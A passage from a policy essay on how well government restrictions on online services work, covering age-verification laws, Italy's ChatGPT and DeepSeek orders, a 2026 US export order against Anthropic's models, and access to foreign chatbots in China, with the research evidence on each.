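The two sides are partly talking about different people, so both can be right. But the government's argument has a weakness here, because ADP was off by default. If most offenders never change their settings, Apple could unlock their backups before the order. The order affected people who had sought better protection or would have done so later, and they are the most likely to find another tool.

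Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 suspects use iCloud and 50 of them would turn on ADP. If the government makes Apple withdraw it and 30 of the 50 move to another tool, the police gain access to 20 more backups, or 2 per cent of the total. Suppose instead that ADP were the default and all 1,000 suspects had it. If the same 30 left after its withdrawal, the police would gain access to the other 970 backups. The order therefore makes more sense as a way to stop Apple from making ADP the default than as a response to the number of people who had chosen it.

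### Why default settings matter

Companies pay a great deal to be the default option because users tend to leave settings alone. Documents from the American antitrust case against Google show that it paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in the Safari browser, although users can switch to another in seconds. Foreign customers in the 1990s similarly tended to keep browsers with 40-bit encryption as they were, although they could have strengthened them with an add-on.

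A government that orders a company to change a default doesn't have to find or punish individual users. A few companies make the software on nearly all phones, and each can change a setting for a whole country at once, even for people who have never heard of the law. But the change works poorly against anyone with a strong reason to undo it, and what the law achieves depends heavily on those companies' decisions.

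The same approach could remove much casual use of AI, because phones and computers now come with AI assistants installed. Apple can withhold these in particular places, as it did when it kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the European Union until 2025, citing the EU's competition rules. A government could order device makers to turn off their assistants for accounts registered in the country, and many people who use AI only because it appears beside their email would stop. The order would have little effect on people who had installed a separate chatbot app, unless the government also acted against that app, and no effect on people running a local model.

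## Age limits online in Britain, Australia and US states

Britain, Australia and 25 US states have passed laws to keep children away from online pornography or social media. They enforce these laws through the companies that run websites and apps, because they do not filter all internet traffic as China and Russia do. The companies must check ages, but a user who gets past a check faces no penalty. By the rule in the first section, only friction can deter such a user.

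### How the laws work

| Law | Services covered | What they must do | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, the model for most other states | Websites where more than a third of the content is pornographic | Check that visitors are 18 or over | Up to $5,000 a day |
| Britain | Services with pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Use "highly effective" checks to keep under-18s from seeing it | Up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
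| Australia | Large social media platforms | Take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts | Up to A$49.5 million |

Louisiana's law requiring adult websites to check users' ages, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2023. Adult websites challenged a similar law in Texas as a restriction on free speech, but the Supreme Court upheld it in June 2025. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) concludes that compulsory age checks are now a lasting feature of American internet regulation.

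Pornhub, the largest pornography site, blocked visitors from most of these states rather than check their ages. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) reports that it stayed open in only two states with such laws, Louisiana and Ohio. In the other states, adults lost access along with children, so for Pornhub's users the law worked like a ban on one provider. The next two largest sites, XVideos and XNXX, belong to a Czech company and kept operating without age checks, and Florida has since sued them.

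Britain's Online Safety Act has required age checks since 25 July 2025. A service can estimate a visitor's age from a picture of their face, examine an identity document or verify a payment card, among other methods. Asking visitors to tick a box or type in a birth date is not enough. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom, the communications regulator, counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. That total is about equal to the country's population, but one person may go through several checks.

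Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. The online safety regulator, eSafety, considers ten platforms to be covered, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The law restricts only accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in.

### What American users did

To measure a law's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) uses a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of places without the law. Before the law began, this mix followed the same trend as the place being studied.

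Suppose that before Louisiana's age-limit law, searches for a website there closely followed a weighted average of searches in two states without such a law, with 70 per cent of the weight on state A and 30 per cent on state B. If searches are later 80 in A and 90 in B, the expected figure for Louisiana without the law is 83 (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90). If the actual figure is 41, the law has apparently cut searches by about half. Lang and colleagues used a more general version of this method, which can handle many states whose laws began at different times.

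Lang, Listyg and colleagues studied Google searches in their preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025). In the three months after an age-verification law began, searches for Pornhub were 51 per cent lower than predicted, while searches for XVideos were 48.1 per cent higher and those for VPNs 23.6 per cent higher. The researchers also compared searches with estimates of actual visits and found that the two moved closely together.

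Google publishes search figures on a relative scale and does not break them down by age, so the percentages can't show how many people switched sites or whether any were children. Google also assigns each search to the user's apparent location, so the figures leave out people who connect through a VPN in another state.

Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. Comscore, the company that runs the panel, knows each device's home area and records its visits even through a VPN. The researchers compared states where Pornhub had closed with states where it had not. They worked out what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites before the closures:

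- about 50 hours were already on sites that never introduced restrictions
- 30 continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs
- 10 moved to unrestricted sites
- 10 stopped.

Time on Pornhub fell by 54 per cent, but total viewing of pornography fell by about a tenth. A state official who looked only at Pornhub would overestimate the law's effect.

Sites that ignored the law limited its effect more than VPNs did. Of the 50 hours on restricted sites, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 stopped and 10 moved elsewhere. If every site had imposed restrictions and VPN use had stayed in proportion, as many as 40 of the 100 hours might have stopped. If the states had instead stopped all VPN use while half the market stayed open, and the 30 VPN hours had also split evenly between stopping and moving, only 25 hours would have stopped. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a chatbot ban's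 effect would depend heavily on how many foreign providers ignored it.

The panel missed private browsing windows and contained only adults, so its evidence about children is indirect. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. This suggests that teenagers would also get round the restrictions. But on desktop computers, viewing fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which suggests that the restrictions did reduce children's viewing.

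### British traffic and the rise in VPN use

According to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*, Ofcom found that visits to pornography sites fell by almost a third in the three months after checks began. Pornhub reported a 77 per cent fall in its own British visitors. VPNs may explain part of the difference, because Pornhub would not count people using them as British visitors.

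Britain's ten most popular pornography sites all check ages now, as do most of the top 100. But Ofcom found that almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said the traffic of some sites without checks had "grown exponentially", according to TechRadar's *The age verification effect*. Aylo has a commercial reason to complain about rivals that ignore the law, but Ofcom also found that some sites without checks had become more popular.

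Daily VPN app users rose from about 650,000 before the age checks to more than 1.4 million, then fell back to 900,000, according to Ofcom estimates reported in The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*. Ofcom confirmed in *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* that the figures come from Apptopia, a company that estimates app use.

Not all of the roughly 750,000 extra users at the peak were evading age checks, and nobody knows how many were children. Some were probably adults who didn't want to show identity documents to a pornography site, and others may have become more concerned about privacy in general. Download figures are even less reliable, since one person may install several VPNs, as many Russians do. Both measures also miss people who already had a VPN and began using it to avoid checks, so the number of evaders could be higher or lower than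 the rise suggests.

The size of the increase also depends on the period measured. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, found that searches for VPNs rose 47 per cent in the week a state's law took effect. That is about twice the average rise that Lang and colleagues found over three months.

*Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports a survey of 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17, which BMG Research conducted for the government. The survey found that 26 per cent had used a VPN, most often to keep their online activity private. Only 7 per cent of all the children surveyed said they used one to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games.

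Far more children had got past a check in some other way. In the same survey, 39 per cent said they had got round at least one, most often by giving a false birth date. The survey also found that 37 per cent had picked a website, app or game because it had no checks.

Ofcom's survey found that only 5 per cent of children had bypassed an age check, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. The difference from BMG Research's result may come largely from the questions, because BMG Research included tick boxes and birth dates, which do not count as effective checks under the Online Safety Act. Children may also have withheld information in either survey. In BMG Research's survey, most children answered after a parent had started the questionnaire and handed over the device.

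### Australia's closed accounts

Platforms in Australia removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to the first figures, published in eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. The country has only 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, the regulator's head said in Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts*. That is nearly two accounts per child, and many of them may have been duplicates or no longer in use.

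For *Early days, early insights* (2026), eSafety surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The share who had an account on a platform and had used it in the previous four weeks fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. Australia has roughly 1.9 million children of this age, so this drop would mean about 190,000 fewer account holders. The share who used any of the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

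The survey had no comparison group. The children were also a few months older the second time, which would normally make them more likely to have accounts, so the law's effect may have been somewhat larger than these figures suggest.

Children who still had accounts rarely needed technical skill to keep them. Half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1 per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2 per cent said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4 per cent had used a VPN, but more might do so if the platforms checked ages properly.

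eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, also found that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed. If a face scan wrongly passed a 15-year-old one time in ten, and each attempt were independent, five attempts would give a 41 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.9⁵). Real attempts are not fully independent, because each scan is of the same face, but a child can change the lighting or put on make-up.

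Some children's activity moved to other services. The share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent, and Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, also gained users. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent.

Older children were especially unlikely to comply. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, found that about 25 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying four months after the ban began, and about 5 per cent two months later. According to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, the second survey covered 792 teenagers, of whom 423 had also taken part in the first. The change in respondents could explain part of the fall, but the fall is so large that it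 probably doesn't explain all of it.

Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the low compliance to peer pressure. Teenagers said they would comply only once two-thirds of their peers did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. A ban that closes only some accounts therefore leaves most children with a good reason to stay. Peer pressure should matter less for chatbots, which people can use alone.

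Australia can still put more pressure on the platforms. The government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million (Xinhua, 2026, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*). In October the regulator was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). The law also faces a challenge in the country's highest court, which heard the case in November (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia’s highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

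### Proposals to restrict VPNs

Some politicians and officials now want to restrict VPNs. England's Children's Commissioner called them "absolutely a loophole that needs closing", according to PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to ban companies from supplying VPNs to under-18s, although its vote alone could not make the ban law. The British government plans to bar under-16s from some social media services starting in spring 2027, which would give more children a reason to want a VPN.

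A ban on supplying VPNs to children would require VPN companies to check the age of every customer, including adults who want a VPN to stay anonymous. It would also miss many children. In BMG Research's survey, 43 per cent of child VPN users said a parent paid for the service. Some families install a VPN on the home Wi-Fi, where it covers every device.

Utah's law could make adult sites liable when minors use a VPN to get round age checks, as Jones (2026) explains in *Lawmakers Can’t Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try*. But a site can't tell whether a visitor on a VPN is in Utah or Germany, so to avoid liability it would have to refuse all VPN users or check the age of every visitor worldwide.

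Few sites detect VPNs or check ages worldwide. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) used two commercial VPN services to test 154 adult websites that operate in Europe. Only one site appeared to detect VPNs, and it still admitted connections from the kind of rented cloud servers on which people can run their own VPNs. Two others checked ages wherever the visitor appeared to be. A VPN can't get around a worldwide check, but the site loses visitors in places where no law requires a check.

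Carl Dong, who runs a VPN company, told Jones that anyone with $4 and ten minutes can set up a personal VPN. He thinks bans would push casual users towards free services that sell their data. Dong has a business to protect, and the Chinese evidence on friction suggests that many people would not spend even ten minutes setting one up. But a ban could also disrupt employers' networks, as *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) points out and Russian companies have found.

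### Checks in app stores and on devices

Other lawmakers want to move age checks from individual websites to app stores or operating systems. Utah and Texas have pursued rules for app stores, and Ofcom will publish a report on app stores by January 2027. From 2027, California will make commercial operating systems responsible for recording a user's age. A phone could then establish its owner's age once and report it to each site or app, whether or not the owner used a VPN.

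The main privacy objection to age checks is that they create a system for identifying everyone online. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Jones, wrote that "it's all ultimately about identity". Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders may have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users. Discord had collected the photos to settle disputes about age.

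Louisiana's age-check system sends a pornography site only confirmation that the visitor is over 18, and a phone could do the same. This would keep users' other details from the site, but they would still have to trust whoever examined the original document. Dong also warns that device checks would strengthen Apple and Google, because no other companies could run them on such a scale.

Brown and colleagues add that checks on devices would not stop people from moving to sites that ignore the age signal. A determined user could also change the operating system. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* warned that a California proposal would cover open-source systems such as Linux, but Jones reports that the state's rule exempts them. Without the exemption, California would have to make volunteers around the world add an age check that any user could remove by editing the software.

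## Orders to AI companies: Italy in 2023 and 2025, the United States in 2026

A government that orders a hosted AI model cut off has only one company to deal with, whereas age-check laws cover thousands of websites, many of which ignore them. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gave such an order to OpenAI in 2023 and to DeepSeek in 2025, and the US Commerce Department gave one to Anthropic in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew their models almost immediately. DeepSeek answered that European law did not apply to it, and its website was still open to Italians when the Garante issued its order.

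### Four weeks without ChatGPT

The Garante issued its order on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach involving ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. The order took effect immediately and provisionally limited OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante also said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models and did not check users' ages.

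The order concerned data, not access. But a hosted chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, and questions often contain personal details, so the practical way to obey was to stop serving people in Italy. OpenAI already had the tools to do this because it geoblocked China and several other countries, and by 1 April it had blocked Italy too. According to TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban*, OpenAI also refunded Italian subscribers and stopped renewing their subscriptions.

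OpenAI had no office in the European Union at the time, but it had appointed a legal representative there and risked losing paying customers. It faced a fine of up to 4 per cent of its annual revenue, and regulators in France, Germany and Ireland were taking an interest in the case. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, notes that the company immediately offered to cooperate.

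OpenAI's managers met the Garante's commissioners by video on 5 April. Six days later, in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority set nine conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, which meant that it had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT
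- show this notice to Italian users when they signed up or first came back
- let people in Italy object to the use of their data for training
- let them correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was impossible
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest", and not on its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their data
- ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

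The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI said it had "addressed or clarified the issues", according to an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists among the changes a form that let all European users exclude their conversations from training data. Italy's order therefore changed the service across Europe. The new age check was weak because it relied on the age users typed in, a method that no longer satisfies British law for pornography sites.

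### What happened to programmers' output

Two economists at Monash University, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used the sudden block to study how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. Their data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The site records the time of every public action.

Simply comparing Italian programmers before and after the block would mislead if everyone's output was changing that week, for instance because Easter was near. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Italy:

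effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Suppose the share of Italian programmers who publish some work on a given day rises from 20 to 21 per cent, while the share in neighbouring countries rises from 20 to 23 per cent. Output in Italy has risen, but the block's estimated effect is a reduction of two percentage points (1 − 3). The method assumes that, without the block, Italy's share would have risen by as much as its neighbours' did. A strike in Italy in the same week would make the estimate unreliable.

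Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first results of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) while the block was still in force. They compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reported that the Italian users' output fell by around 50 per cent for two business days and then recovered.

That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to install, and only users who had listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On any given day, about 2.4 per cent of these users published a release. The estimated effect was a fall of 1.2 percentage points, or half. With roughly 960 such users in Italy, this comes to about 23 fewer cases of a developer publishing a release over the two days (960 × 2 × 0.012).

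Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did the output of users without an organisation. The main table contains 16 comparisons. If the block had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 56 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) that at least one would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. This probably overstates the risk of a false positive, because the comparisons overlap and releases were the researchers' preferred measure, but it is still a reason not to rely heavily on one result.

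The researchers have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). The new paper covers 36,358 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries and measures whether each user produced any output on a given day. It compares the four working days from 3 to 6 April with the same weekdays one week earlier. The researchers no longer found a large fall in output. Across all users, the estimated effect was slightly positive and too small to distinguish from zero.

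The results differed by experience, measured by the age of a user's GitHub account. Among users who had joined in 2017 or later, the chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 10 per cent for two business days, then gradually fell back. Project owners also accepted more of their code. More experienced users' overall output did not change systematically, but they resolved slightly fewer of the bugs and requests that others had reported.

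Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often wrote faulty code in 2023, and that beginners lost time because they could not spot the mistakes. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. The data cannot confirm either explanation, because GitHub does not record who used ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available to Italians throughout the block, so the block did not test how programmers would work without AI.

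The revised study is the more reliable version, and it provides no evidence that the block seriously harmed programming in Italy. It is a poor guide to the effects of a similar ban today, because current models are far better at writing code and programmers use them for much more of their work.

### How many Italians got round the block

A VPN could get around OpenAI's geoblock, at least for people whose accounts still worked. To look for signs of this, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted comparison group. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were higher than predicted by about 52 points on Google's relative scale. The difference faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found a VPN and stopped searching.

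They also examined use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. The number of Italians who entered Tor through its publicly listed computers hardly changed, but the number who used unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites and censors to recognise, rose by about 9 per cent.

The 2024 paper calls this evidence tentative. People who searched for a VPN may not have installed one, and neither source records connections to ChatGPT. The researchers also note that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices, so people may have found it easier to bypass the block at home than at work.

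Figures from VPN sellers are weaker still. AtlasVPN told TechRadar that its traffic from Italy had risen by 400 per cent, but the company had an obvious interest in reporting a rise. The report also gives no starting number, so the increase could have been from 1,000 users to 5,000 or from a million to five million. Some Italians clearly did get round the block, but there is no good public estimate of how many.

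### DeepSeek denies that it is in Italy

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek how they handled personal data. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. They added that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores and that European data protection law did not apply to them.

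The Garante disagreed, because the law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the European Union, and Italians were using DeepSeek. On 30 January it ordered both companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that they stored this data in China, published their privacy policy only in English and had appointed no representative in the EU. It also opened an investigation, as it announced in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

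The Garante checked the service that day and found only part of it closed. Dataconomy's *La prima pietra l'Italia blocca DeepSeek rispetto alle preoccupazioni sulla privacy* (2025) reported the next day that some people who already had the app were still getting answers. datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* notes that the model was also free to copy and modify.

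| Way of using DeepSeek | What Italians could do on 30 and 31 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Downloading the app | Nothing, because it had gone from Apple's and Google's stores |
| An app already on the phone | Some users could still get answers |
| The website, with an existing account | Log in as usual |
| The website, with a new account | Try to register, although DeepSeek was limiting registrations and blamed cyberattacks |
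| A copy of the weights | Download and run it, or use it through another company |

The app download was the only route that had closed, and DeepSeek had closed it before the order. The Garante threatened the companies with fines and criminal penalties, but it would have found it very hard to collect a fine from firms with no office or representative in Italy. DeepSeek's chatbot was also free, so the company had much less Italian revenue to protect than OpenAI did.

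The Garante addressed its order only to the two Chinese companies. Italy already makes network operators block unlicensed gambling sites and pirated football broadcasts, so the state had a way to block DeepSeek's website without the company's help. Other governments avoided relying on the company by banning DeepSeek only on official devices, which they control.

The order did not cover copies of the weights that other people ran. The full version of DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 336 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, far too much for a home computer. But DeepSeek had also released smaller models trained on R1's answers, and the smallest ran on an ordinary laptop. From the Garante's point of view, this gap was minor because a local model sends no data to China.

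### The American order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in software. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards.

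At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason in the letter for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

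The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is an export regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Officials can use this second power very quickly because they need only write to the company. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

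Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown by 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic complied even though its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

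### Why Americans lost access as well

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company cut them off. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Geoblocking would not have helped, because an internet address does not show a user's nationality. The order barred access for a Canadian student in Chicago and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not for an American on holiday in Paris. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, expected the "deemed export" rule to explain this reach. Under that US rule, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export.

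A company in this position has to decide whether a group of customers is worth the legal risk. In simplified form, it should keep serving a group only if

share permitted × profit per user > share forbidden × expected penalty per user.

As an invented example, suppose that 95 per cent of the people connecting from American addresses are American, and that each user brings in a profit of $20 a month. The left side is then $19. With 5 per cent of users forbidden, the right side is also $19 if the expected penalty for serving one of them is $380. US export law allows civil penalties of more than $300,000 per violation. Even if the government punished only one violation in 500, the expected penalty would be at least $600. On these numbers, Anthropic should cut off the whole group, although 19 of every 20 people in it have done nothing the order forbids.

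A company is likely to over-comply in this way whenever it cannot tell permitted users from forbidden ones and the penalties are high. Pornhub made a similar choice when it closed to adults in most American states with age-check laws, although it could have checked ages and chose not to. OpenAI had an easier task in Italy because the Garante's order applied to people in one country, and geoblocking could roughly identify them.

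The Commerce Department first relaxed the American order on 26 June, when it let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could check a customer's name against this list far more easily than it could check the nationality of everyone who logged in.

The department withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

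The government, like the Garante, had won changes in return. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. Both companies had a strong reason to settle quickly, because they lost customers every day of the shutdown.

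### What a worldwide shutdown could and could not stop

Anthropic cut off everybody, which also closed the usual ways around a ban. In 2023, someone in Italy could use a VPN to appear to be in France, where ChatGPT still worked. In June 2026, Fable 5 didn't work in any country, so a VPN couldn't restore access and resellers had no working accounts to share.

Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the encryption controls of the 1990s, had generally failed. The comparison is weak for a hosted model because people who downloaded the encryption program PGP had a copy on their own computers, whereas Fable's customers had only an account with a company that could switch the model off.

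Few governments could force an AI company to close a service worldwide, because the order has to come from a state with power over the company's whole business. Britain demanded a worldwide change from Apple but got one only for British users. Italy could reasonably expect OpenAI to stop serving Italians, but if it had demanded that ChatGPT close everywhere, OpenAI would have had good reason to leave Italy and fight the order.

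After the shutdown, people could still use other models, including Anthropic's older ones, which the company left running. Anthropic tested whether its older models and several rivals could find the flaws described in the Amazon report, and said that many could, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in making the report look harmless. But if it was right, foreigners could still do what had worried the government, and the Commerce Department had no power to withdraw Kimi.

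Baker McKenzie advised businesses to prepare for the sudden loss of an AI model and to consider spreading their work across several. It also noted calls in Europe to develop AI locally so that foreign governments could not cut off access. If businesses follow this advice, a later order against one American company will disrupt them less, and more of them will keep working with a rival's model.

The order also worried people because it showed that a department could close a product within hours, with few checks on its reasons. Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as punishment, since Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's contract terms and President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using its models. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress called the action a significant new use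 of export powers, with consequences for the whole American AI industry.

The legal basis is also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether an AI company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question, since the weights stay on the company's servers and only the text of the answer is sent abroad. If a court ruled that an answer is not an export, the department might need a new law before it could issue another such order. Anthropic obeyed at once and settled within three weeks, so the question remained open.

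## Foreign AI models in China and the market that resells them

Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June 2026 was an exception. Normally OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers in China but serve most of the world, so people in China can still reach their models through VPNs and resellers. Foreign chatbots are harder to access in China than almost anywhere else, because the providers, the network and the law all restrict access. Chinese developers still use American models, and many pay far less for them than Americans do.

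### Three layers of restriction

The providers impose the first layer of restrictions. When ChatGPT was new, users needed an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country to open an account. In July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking Chinese traffic to its API, which lets other software send requests to its models. According to Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, Anthropic has the strictest controls of any provider and also asks for a foreign payment card with a matching billing address (Qian 2026).

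The second layer is the Great Firewall, which blocks the providers' websites for anyone without a VPN or some other way round.

The third is a set of rules, in force since August 2023, that require a company to pass a safety assessment and register an AI service before offering it to the public. Registered services must "adhere to core socialist values", and the authorities had approved 117 products by mid-2024, according to *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*. The rules apply to whoever offers the service and exempt companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public.

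The American companies want to keep their models away from Chinese competitors and the Chinese state, while the Chinese government wants to control what chatbots tell its citizens. None of the three layers punishes people for asking a foreign chatbot a question, though they run a small risk of a fine for using a VPN.

### ChatGPT in scientific papers

*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024; published in *Quantitative Science Studies* in 2025) provides the best measurement of how well these restrictions worked. OpenAI does not publish usage figures for countries where its chatbot is forbidden, so the researchers looked for traces of ChatGPT in scientists' writing, since early versions overused words such as "delve" and "intricate".

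The researchers asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. The classifier averaged the probabilities from four standard statistical methods and labelled an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average was above 50 per cent.

On abstracts not used to train it, the classifier was right 97 per cent of the time in biology and medicine and 94 per cent in a second collection, mostly computing, physics and mathematics. The researchers also tested it on 70 papers whose authors had declared that they used AI and 70 older papers from the same journals. It was right about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for GPTZero, a commercial detector.

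AI detectors sometimes mistake non-native speakers' English for AI-generated text, which could have distorted the comparison between countries. Bao and colleagues tested for this by running the classifier on papers posted before ChatGPT's release. In biology and medicine, it wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of papers from countries that OpenAI later refused to serve and 2.0 per cent of the rest. In the other collection, it flagged fewer papers from the restricted countries than from the rest.

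The researchers then applied the classifier to about 340,000 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. By August 2023, it detected ChatGPT use in about 12.6 per cent of new preprints. The share was 22.3 per cent for China and 11.1 per cent for countries where ChatGPT was legally available.

Classifier errors do not explain this gap. The measured share depends on the true share as follows:

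measured share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

If the classifier catches 95 per cent of assisted abstracts and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the others, which is close to its test results, the true shares would be about 21 per cent in China and 9 per cent in the countries with legal access. Equal error rates in both groups make the measured gap slightly smaller than the true gap.

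The paper's summary describes use as "7.7% higher" in restricted countries, which almost certainly means 7.7 percentage points. An increase of 7.7 per cent on a base of 11.1 per cent would give only 12 per cent, yet the figure for China, which produced over 80 per cent of the restricted countries' preprints, was 22.3 per cent. The paper's statistical models, which compare preprints from the same month and allow for differences between subjects, also give their results in percentage points.

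| Preprints compared | Difference in the first ten weeks | Difference up to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and related fields | −2.1 points | +2.2 points |
| Asian countries only, all fields | −0.7 points | +2.2 points |

A positive number means more use in the restricted countries. None of the differences in the first ten weeks is statistically significant, but all three in the longer period are. The ten-week period matters because ChatGPT had no major public rival then, so the classifier was very unlikely to be detecting use of another chatbot. The longer period includes seven months after Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the Chinese public at the end of August 2023, but Chinese use was already about twice as high before then.

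Restricted countries might still have used ChatGPT even more if OpenAI had served them. Scientists who write in English as a foreign language gain more from a tool that polishes it, so Chinese scientists have more reason to want ChatGPT than British ones. Bao and colleagues therefore separately compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. If the restrictions had greatly reduced use, China should have fallen behind countries such as South Korea, but it did not.

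This comparison is useful but inconclusive, because Chinese and South Korean scientists may differ in other ways, such as how much pressure they face to publish in English. Kreitmeir and Raschky could compare Italian programmers before and during the 2023 block, but OpenAI has never served China, so nobody knows what Chinese use would have been with legal access.

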